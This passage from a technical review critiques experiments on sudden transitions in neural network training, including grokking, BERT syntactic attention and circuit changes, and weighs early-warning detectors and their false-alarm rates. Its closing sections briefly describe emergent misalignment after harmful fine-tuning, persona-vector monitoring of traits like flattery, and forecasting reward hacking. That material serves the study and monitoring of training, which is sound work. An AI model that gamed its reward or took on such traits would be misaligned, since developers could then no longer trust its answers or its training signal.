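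They conclude that the formation of the heads harms the match indirectly, by changing what the model learns afterwards. That is plausible, but a penalty that only slowed learning would also keep a model closer to its early, more humanlike state. Comparing the models at equal loss as well as at equal training time would help distinguish these explanations.

### Ranking the tests

The available tests differ in how many of the rival explanations they can exclude. From most to least informative, they are:

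1. **Install the change early.** Damage to a network can easily delay a jump but is unlikely to bring it forward. Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys and Singh and colleagues' clamping are both tests of this kind.
2. **Vary its strength.** If the change drives the jump, a little more of it should move the date a little, and a lot more should move it further. Side effects may also grow with the strength of the intervention, so researchers need to measure those too.
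3. **Delay it.** Researchers suppress the change, release it at different steps and check whether the jump follows each release. A jump after release shows that suppression had not permanently ruined the network.
4. **Block it for the whole run.** If the jump never comes, the change may be necessary, but the blocking may also have damaged something else.
5. **Repeat across seeds.** If the change drives the jump, runs in which it comes unusually early should also jump early. A third factor or a by-product could produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence of cause by itself. The other four tests still need repeated seeds, because a single run may jump early by chance.

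Every intervention also needs a matched control, a similar intervention of the same size aimed at something else. Lowering the learning rate would delay almost any jump, and so would a penalty that happened to shrink the gradients. The case that an internal change caused the jump is good if installing the change makes the jump happen earlier, suppressing the change delays it, and a matched control does neither. Successfully predicting an unfamiliar effect, such as Varma and colleagues' ungrokking, strengthens the case further.

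### Forked runs and compensation

Forked runs make these comparisons much cleaner because the continuations share everything up to the fork and then differ in only one respect, such as a penalty on the internal change. The researcher has to restore the training algorithm's state as well as the weights, since most algorithms store running averages of past gradients.

Several unchanged continuations with different data orders are also needed to show how much runs differ by chance. If the unchanged runs jump anywhere between steps 11,000 and 13,000, a modified run that jumps at step 12,500 provides no evidence of an effect.

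What the experiment tests depends on when the training run is forked to block the change. Blocking the change from the start tests whether the network can learn the task without it. Blocking it from late in the plateau tests whether the rest of the mechanism can still produce a jump if this part stops developing. Blocking it after the jump begins can only test whether the network needs it to keep the ability.

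Blocking experiments have another problem, called compensation, in which blocking one route lets another develop. Suppose a network can solve a task by route A, which takes 10,000 steps to form, or by route B, which takes 10,300. In ordinary training, A forms first, and B never develops because the loss is already low. If a researcher blocks A, the jump comes at step 10,300. With checkpoints every 500 steps, A would seem irrelevant, although it produced the jump in every ordinary run.

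If the network needs 40,000 steps to learn the ability through B, and the researcher stops the blocked run at 30,000, the ability will seem to require A. Training for longer makes this mistake less likely. If a blocked run succeeds, researchers should also examine the network to find out what replaced A, and then block both mechanisms.

### Syntactic attention in masked language models

Chen and colleagues applied several of these tests to BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. To measure this, the researchers found the head that best identifies each type of relation, then calculated the attachment score, which is the share of words for which the chosen heads pick out the right grammatical partner.

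In three runs with different seeds, the attachment score rose sharply within a short window and then levelled off. The loss fell steeply at the same time, around steps 20,000 to 30,000, and kept falling after the score levelled off. Accuracy on the BLiMP grammar test began to rise sharply during this later part of the drop, so the attention structure came before the grammatical ability.

Some third factors are unlikely to explain this sequence. The learning rate finished its initial rise at step 10,000, well before the change. To check whether training had begun to take larger steps, Chen and colleagues also plotted the results against the distance the weights had moved, and the changes were still abrupt. They were also abrupt under continuous measures of attention and grammar, so a threshold in the scoring did not create them.

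The researchers then intervened by adding a term to the training loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j).

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, and the sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words. The quantity γ(i, j) is the highest attention any head gives from word i to word j, plus the highest from j to i. A positive λ suppresses the structure, and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

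| Training | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP accuracy at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% |

When the attention structure was suppressed throughout training, neither it nor the grammatical ability had a clear onset. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the table supports a weaker claim, because the suppressed model still scored 17 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing on BLiMP, compared with 24 points for the ordinary model. They acknowledge that the model eventually compensates by finding other ways to represent some of these abilities.

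Promoting the structure made it form earlier and lowered the loss early in training. But the final loss was much worse and grammatical ability was no better, so more of the structure evidently doesn't always help. In the promoted runs, grammatical ability began to improve before the attachment score levelled off, which suggests that this ability requires only a certain amount of the structure.

Such a threshold could also explain why final attachment scores had no visible relationship with grammar scores in 25 other BERT models. If all 25 had passed it, the remaining differences in attachment score would not affect grammar scores. The published R² values are −317 and below, which is impossible for a line fitted to the same points by least squares. The scatter plots are therefore better evidence than these values.

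The delay experiments show how compensation can complicate the results. When Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress the syntactic structure, the loss dropped early, at about step 6,000. The model seemed to be learning an alternative strategy that made more use of distant words. When they lifted the penalty at step 3,000, before this drop, the structure formed sooner than in an ordinary run and reached a higher level. Lifting it later produced a weaker rise, and eventually none. Lifting it in the middle of the alternative transition gave the worst results on every measure.

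The network therefore learned something else while one change was delayed, and that could prevent the original mechanism from forming. The benefit of brief suppression was also temporary, as the table's figures for step 300,000 show.

The penalty probably also discourages attention to nearby words, because grammatically related words are often close together. In the suppressed models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. A better control would penalise attention between unrelated words at the same distances. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with the structure they measured. With that caveat, the experiment is good evidence that syntactic attention contributes to the grammar jump in ordinary training.

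### Controlling the geometry of representations

General measures of geometry often change around grokking, which makes them natural targets for the same kind of test. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, tried to control how many directions a network's activations use. The measure, effective dimensionality, comes from the variances μ₁, μ₂, … of the activations along their principal directions:

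D = (Σ μᵢ)² / Σ μᵢ².

For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. The intervention adds a penalty to the training loss. This penalty is the total variance outside the d\* directions with the most variance, summed over hidden layers. With d\* = 1, the variances above give a penalty of 2. In the main experiments on a feedforward network, the penalty starts at step 2,000 and rises to full strength over the next 333 steps.

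Kazanskii used 30 per cent of the examples for training and counted a run as grokked when its test accuracy stayed above 99.9 per cent for 100 steps. These are the average steps at which that happened, using the best penalty settings for each task and network:

| Network and task | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, addition modulo 97 | 362,100 | 6,900 |
| Feedforward, division modulo 97 | 330,900 | 8,400 |
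| Feedforward, combining permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 |
| Transformer, addition modulo 97 | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Transformer, division modulo 97 | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Transformer, combining permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 |

The effect on the feedforward network is large, and on addition it appears across a broad range of settings. It also depends on when the penalty begins. On addition, the average grokking step was about 7,000 when the penalty started at step 2,000, but 21,900 when it started at step 500 and 25,500 when it started at step 16,000. The permutation result is less robust because it required a strong penalty. With a weaker one, the average grokking step ranged from about 149,000 to 274,000.

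These experiments establish that the intervention changes when networks grok. To attribute the change to dimensionality, though, the measurements would have to fit that explanation, and some do not. Kazanskii reports that a collapse in dimensionality preceded grokking in every run, and dates it to the step at which the last hidden layer falls below half its initial value:

| Feedforward network on addition | Collapse | Grokking | Gap |
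|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19,100 | 283,400 | 264,300 |
| Penalty with d\* = 64 | 3,700 | 5,900 | 2,200 |
| Penalty with d\* = 8 | 3,800 | 6,700 | 2,900 |

Ordinary networks had already halved their dimensionality by step 19,100 but needed another 264,000 steps to grok, so a collapse of that size clearly isn't enough to trigger grokking. (The paper also describes dimensionality in an ordinary run as staying high until close to the transition, which is hard to reconcile with halving so early.) Changing the target number of directions also made little difference. If that number controlled the timing, allowing 64 of the layer's 128 directions should have had a noticeably different effect from allowing 8.

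The penalty may instead work by changing optimisation in other ways. Unlike effective dimensionality, the penalty depends on the overall size of the activations. Halving every activation in the earlier example reduces the variances to 1, 0.25 and 0.25 and the penalty from 2 to 0.5, but leaves the effective dimensionality at 2. A network can therefore reduce the penalty partly by shrinking its activations, to the extent that its normalisation layers allow.

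The penalty also adds a gradient during the plateau, when the training loss and its gradient are already small. The training algorithm, AdamW, scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so an extra loss term can change steps throughout the network. Either effect could speed up the removal of memorised answers even if low dimensionality plays no special role.

Much of the geometric penalty's apparent 52-fold acceleration of grokking on addition reflects a weakly regularised baseline. The ordinary runs used a weight decay of 0.1. Raising it to 1.0, with no geometric penalty, cut the average grokking step from 362,100 to 27,200, though this varied widely between runs. Runs with the geometric penalty still grokked about four times as fast as those with the stronger weight decay.

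Kazanskii did not compare the penalty with one that shrinks total variance without favouring a few directions. That control, matched for its effect on weight size and training steps, would most directly isolate the effect of geometry. Penalising the same number of randomly chosen directions would be another useful control.

The penalty can also prevent grokking. With a target of four directions, it roughly halved the grokking time of a transformer with 32 activations per token. With 64 activations per token, all five ordinary runs grokked within 200,000 steps, but only two of the five penalised runs did. With 128, only one penalised run did. Low-dimensional representations therefore do not guarantee generalisation, and a target that helps one network can rule out the solution that another would have found. Kazanskii accepts that the experiments do not show that dimensionality is the only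 cause of grokking.

Xu's interventions produced a different pattern. Suppressing the part of the gradient outside the few directions along which the attention weights mostly move prevented grokking, and stronger suppression had a larger effect across four arithmetic operations. Artificially raising the curvature measure had no effect. These results suggest that training needs movement outside those few directions, and that growing curvature is either a by-product or only one of several requirements.

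The blocking result also needs a control. The networks have about 290,000 weights and the subspace has at most 24 directions, so almost every direction in which the weights can move lies outside it. Blocking most movement outside the subspace could stop a network from learning almost anything. The result would be evidence for a specific cause of grokking only if the networks still grokked when an equally large part of the gradient was removed in other directions.

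### When the components change but the algorithm stays

Even with a well-designed intervention, researchers must decide what counts as the internal change. It could be a change in one attention head, a type of head, or the algorithm that several heads carry out together. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) shows that these can develop differently during training.

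They looked for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks was to supply the missing name in sentences about Mary and John, as in Ge and colleagues' experiments. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much each connection between components mattered, then searched for the smallest set that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the signals on all other connections with those from a sentence that calls for the opposite answer. They also scored the heads in each circuit for particular functions.

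Name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it, emerged between about 2 and 8 billion training tokens, during or just before the improvement on this task. Tigges and colleagues consider it reasonably certain that these heads and the others in the circuit are responsible for the ability. Their evidence goes beyond timing, because the circuits show that the models use the heads at those checkpoints. But the researchers did not prevent the heads from forming, so they did not test whether the ability would have developed without them.

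Heads that performed a function at one checkpoint sometimes performed it weakly or not at all later, though the model's accuracy did not fall. Successor heads, for example, recognise an item in a sequence and raise the score of the next one, which helps a model choose a plausible end date for a war that began in 1732. The model still performed as well on these dates after the heads' measured successor behaviour declined. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads might have been doing this job, each with a larger influence on the output.

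For the task with two names, Tigges and colleagues found that the overall algorithm stayed the same even as different heads came to implement it. The number of connections in a circuit could also fluctuate considerably over training, and its components sometimes changed late in training. The algorithm's stability has only been shown for a simple task, and a circuit that preserves 80 per cent of performance may leave out a secondary mechanism. Tigges and colleagues note that there is no definitive way to check that a circuit is complete.

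The head that performs a given step can change during training, which can mislead a researcher who starts from the finished model. Suppose head 3 performs a step of the algorithm when the ability appears, and head 7 takes over much later. Tracing head 7 back through the checkpoints would suggest that the internal change came long after the jump, and ablating head 3 in the final model would suggest that it never mattered. To attribute the jump to a particular head, researchers have to identify the circuit again at checkpoints around the jump and intervene there. Attributing it to the algorithm requires blocking the step itself, whichever head performs it, because if only one head is blocked, another may take over.

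## Can internal measurements warn of a transition before it happens?

An internal change can be a useful warning of a jump without causing it, as long as it reliably comes first and is rare in runs where no jump follows. But nearly all the evidence that internal changes come first is retrospective, because researchers looked for signs of the jump after they knew when it had happened.

### From precursor to forecast

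In a retrospective study, researchers can try several measures and thresholds on a finished run until they find a combination that signals the jump in advance. A forecast can use only the checkpoints saved so far, with the measure and threshold fixed beforehand. It can give a false alarm or fail to warn of a jump before it happens. Researchers can also test a fixed rule by replaying saved logs from other runs. This test is fair if the rule uses no data from later checkpoints and some of the runs never jump.

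Lead time, the number of steps from alarm to onset, does not distinguish these cases. It can be calculated only for runs that had both an alarm and a jump, so a detector that is usually wrong can still have a long average lead time.

Researchers cannot simply use measures such as restricted and excluded loss in advance, because these measures are built from the finished mechanism. In the extreme case, a researcher could measure how closely the current weights resemble the final ones. This similarity would approach its maximum in every run, including runs that never learned the task, because each run is compared with its own final weights.

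Researchers can partly avoid the problem by working out a mechanism in one run and looking for the same kind in the next. The induction score suits this approach because its definition does not depend on which head becomes the induction head. But the approach works only for mechanisms that researchers already understand, and a new network may learn a different solution, as the clock and pizza networks did.

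### Three detectors for grokking

Three papers from 2026 propose alarms that do not require knowing the circuit. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extends the curvature measure from modular arithmetic to two other tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reports how many brackets are still open at each point in a string. For two batches of examples, A and B, the measure is

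D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ × ‖η g_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after updates in each order, g_A and g_B are the gradients and η is the step size. The alarm sounds when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training. Xu had fixed this rule in the modular arithmetic work.

D depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature. If both gradients halve and the curvature stays the same, the numerator roughly halves and the denominator falls to a quarter, so D roughly doubles. Some of the rise in D could therefore come from gradients shrinking as the network finishes memorising.

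In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) measures how well the activations just before the output layer separate unseen examples by their correct answer. He divides the average squared distance between the centres of different answers' activations by the average squared distance of examples from their own centre. If one answer's examples lie at 0 and 2 on a line and another's at 3 and 5, the centres are at 1 and 4, so the ratio is 9/1 = 9. If the examples then move halfway towards their centres, the ratio rises to 9/0.25 = 36. Golwala treats it as a warning when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold chosen on one seed and kept for every experiment.

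The third method looks for a break in the way a network's outputs change. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, follow these steps:

1. At each training step, record the log probability of the right answer on 100 fixed training examples.
2. Summarise the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.
3. Over a short window of training, fit a linear rule that predicts each group of successive summaries from the group before it.
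4. Reconstruct the window from the main components of that rule and compute the relative error, called the residual.
5. Sound the alarm if the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two successive windows.

A small residual means the outputs are changing in a simple, regular way. The method uses the network's outputs, so it is only loosely an internal measurement. When Wang and colleagues used hidden activations instead, the alarm did not go off in any of four grokking runs. They attribute this to a set-up designed for single numbers rather than to a lack of information in the activations. They set the two thresholds by rule of thumb, without tuning them, and tested the alarm on new seeds.

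### How much warning they give

| Detector | Onset threshold | Lead time in steps | Grokking runs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, SCAN | 98%, three checks running | 800 to 112,000 | 1 of 12 | Not counted |
| Xu, Dyck | 98%, three checks running | 200 to 65,000 | 0 of 15 | Not counted |
| Golwala, multiplication | 95% | 950 on average | 0 of 8 | No runs to test |
| Wang and colleagues, addition | 99% | 1,068 (median) | 1 of 5 | 6 of 12 runs |

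These thresholds place onset near the end of the rise in accuracy, which lengthens the lead. For three seeds on the Dyck task at one learning rate, Xu reports an average lead of about 4,700 steps when onset requires 98 per cent accuracy at three successive checks. In a second analysis with the same settings and seeds, onset is the first check to reach 95 per cent, and the average lead falls to 800 steps.

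Golwala's alarm may not give much more warning than tracking accuracy would. In a separate set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7 per cent in one run, between 32 and 37 per cent in three, and 99 per cent in the other. Guessing would give about 1 per cent. An alarm set to sound when accuracy passed 5 per cent would probably have sounded at about the same time in most of these runs, and it would not require examining the activations.

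A detector should also predict onset better than a fixed step count does. In Golwala's eight main runs, onset came at step 5,100 on average. An alarm that always sounded at step 4,000 would have preceded onset in every run, by 1,100 steps on average, which is longer than the detector's lead. But the detector does give some information about timing. Predicting onset 950 steps after the detector's alarm gives a typical error of 250 steps, compared with about 470 for always predicting step 5,100. Both predictions use averages from the same eight runs, so the errors would probably be larger on new runs.

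The fixed baseline also prevents the method from warning of early transitions. When Golwala trained on 40 per cent of the examples instead of 30, the network reached onset at step 3,000, just as the method was taking its baseline, and the alarm came 500 steps later. With 50 per cent, the alarm and onset both came at step 3,100, the first check after the baseline. Golwala says there was no advance warning because representation and accuracy change together when data is plentiful. That may be true, but this rule could not have warned before onset in either case.

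Xu's alarm poorly predicts when grokking will start. On SCAN, it always went off between steps 700 and 3,000, but grokking started anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. In two runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

Xu fits the lead times with a power law, in which lead grows slightly faster than the grokking step, and argues that the warning is best in slow runs. But an alarm that sounded at step 1,000 in every run would produce the same pattern. The lead would be 1,000 steps for a run that grokked at step 2,000 and 99,000 for one that grokked at step 100,000, so a 50-fold increase in grokking time would give a 99-fold increase in lead. The formula also fails for the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000. It gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training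 began.

Golwala also cut weight decay to a tenth of its value when the alarm sounded, which delayed onset from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average. Golwala takes this as a sign that the measure tracks a condition underlying generalisation. But weight decay strongly affects grokking anyway, and Golwala did not try the same cut at other times for comparison.

### How often the alarm is false

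Only Wang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate. On the new seeds, their rule raised an alarm in four of the five runs that grokked and six of the twelve that did not. Thus 40 per cent of the runs with an alarm grokked, compared with 29 per cent of all runs. A threshold of five times the baseline in a single window caught all five grokking runs but gave false alarms in eleven of the other twelve. On four other seeds, the original rule raised almost no alarms and caught no grokking runs.

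Wang and colleagues also report that the residual is larger for a grokking run than for a non-grokking one about 93 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the residual's value as a warning. An alarm set at twenty times the baseline caught 40 per cent of grokking runs and sounded in 25 per cent of the others. A ranking consistent with those two rates could be correct at most 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 1 = 85 per cent of the time. The 93 per cent figure probably counts large residuals during the jump itself, when a warning is too late. The runs also differed in weight decay, which researchers know before training starts, so a stricter test would check whether the alarm predicts grokking better than weight decay alone.

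Xu reports no false positives among six control runs because none of them grokked, regardless of whether they set off the alarm. In Xu's modular arithmetic experiments, the measure rose to at most 47 times its baseline on the operations that never generalised and to at least 513 times on those that did. In hindsight, a threshold of 100 times baseline would separate the two groups perfectly. But their curves overlapped early in training, and both groups met the alarm rule's tenfold condition.

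The problem is worse for anyone watching a long run. Suppose that a measure wrongly crosses its threshold at 2 per cent of ordinary checkpoints, and that a run has 500 checkpoints and one real transition. The expected number of false alarms is

500 × 0.02 = 10.

A measure that gives a false alarm at 2% of checkpoints would produce about 10 false alarms in a run of 500 checkpoints. Even if it never misses the transition, only about one alarm in eleven is real. If the checkpoints were independent, the chance of a run without a false alarm would be 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. Watching 20 such measures would produce about 200 false alarms. To average one false alarm in 20 runs, a single measure would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 checkpoints.

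Requiring two crossings in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if checkpoints were independent, when the chance would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. Neighbouring checkpoints are far from independent, because a measure that has drifted above its threshold usually stays there. Wang and colleagues' rule required two successive windows and still gave a false alarm in half of the runs that never grokked.

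### Recall circuits in factual learning

Precursors also appear outside grokking. In *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a synthetic task that required recalling facts about individuals. Performance plateaued while the models formed attention circuits that support recall, then improved quickly as they acquired precise knowledge. The plateau was shorter when some individuals appeared in the data much more often than others.

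This circuit is a more useful precursor than a general rise in curvature because it has a known role in the ability that follows. A researcher could define it on one run and look for it in the next. Its appearance would suggest that the model was becoming able to store facts, but wouldn't indicate which facts it would learn. Because the data affects the timing, a lead time measured on one dataset would not apply to another. Zucchet and colleagues identified the circuits in completed experiments, so their result shows that a warning is possible but doesn't measure how often it would be right.

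### Sudden changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with a rank-one adapter, a small addition that can change a weight matrix's output along only one direction, which made the internal change much easier to follow. They found an abrupt change in what the adapter had learned and a corresponding abrupt change in the model's behaviour.

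In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured how the whole distribution of a model's answers changed during this kind of fine-tuning. The size of the gradient peaked before the behaviour changed, so that peak might serve as a warning. To test this, researchers would also need to fine-tune models on harmless data and count the peaks there. Arnold and Lörch also estimated how much of the overall change came from alignment and how much from other properties, such as the length of the answers. A warning based on overall change could therefore be triggered merely because the model's answers had become longer.

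Persona vectors are a more specific way to monitor fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattering the user or making things up. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. In its simplest form, the calculation is

v = average activations when the model shows the trait − average activations when it does not.

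The product v · h then measures how far new activations h lie along that direction. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and fine-tuning moves the average activations from (1.0, 1.0) to (1.3, 1.4), the score rises from 1.4 to 1.9.

Developers can compute the vector before fine-tuning starts, so it does not depend on the finished mechanism. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that changes in a model's personality during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the relevant vector. They could also score the training data against the vector in advance and flag datasets or single examples likely to induce the trait. This method can predict how a model will change but not when, and it covers only traits that somebody has thought to describe. A trait's direction may also move during fine-tuning, and a fixed vector would then miss part of the change.

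Steering along the vector during fine-tuning limited how much of the trait the models acquired. But steering alters the same activations that the monitor measures, so developers who steer during training need a separate test of behaviour.

### Predictions made before the outcome

Researchers have made more progress with forecasts that do not require predicting when a jump will occur. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) studies how to predict whether a model will memorise a particular training sequence, using smaller models or early checkpoints of the same run. It argues for accepting false alarms to miss as few memorised sequences as possible, because a miss can mean training a full-sized model that leaks private text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute.

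Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, forecast abilities without internal measurements. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could use small models to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Internal measurements would need to improve on these forecasts to be worth the extra work.

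In a 2026 paper, Abahana and colleagues predict reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score highly in training while the quality of its answers falls. They combine the reward model's uncertainty, the model's drift from its starting point and the diversity of its outputs. Their prediction scores 0.82 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A developer cannot tell from this score, or from Wang and colleagues' 93 per cent, how many false alarms to expect during a run.

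A proper live test on grokking would take little compute because the networks are small. Researchers could publish the measure, the threshold and a forecast window, such as onset within 2,000 steps of the alarm, then start 100 runs in which only some networks are likely to grok. They would count every alarm and every missed transition, and compare the detector with an alarm set to a fixed step and one based on test loss.

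How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only makes the software save checkpoints every 10 steps instead of every 1,000, ten false alarms use some extra disk space, and a correct alarm gives researchers the closely spaced checkpoints they usually lack. If each alarm halts a large training run, ten false ones would be far too many. Truong suggests pairing a detector with the audit for settling, so that one system could flag an approaching transition and then check whether measurements taken at the transition had reached their final values.
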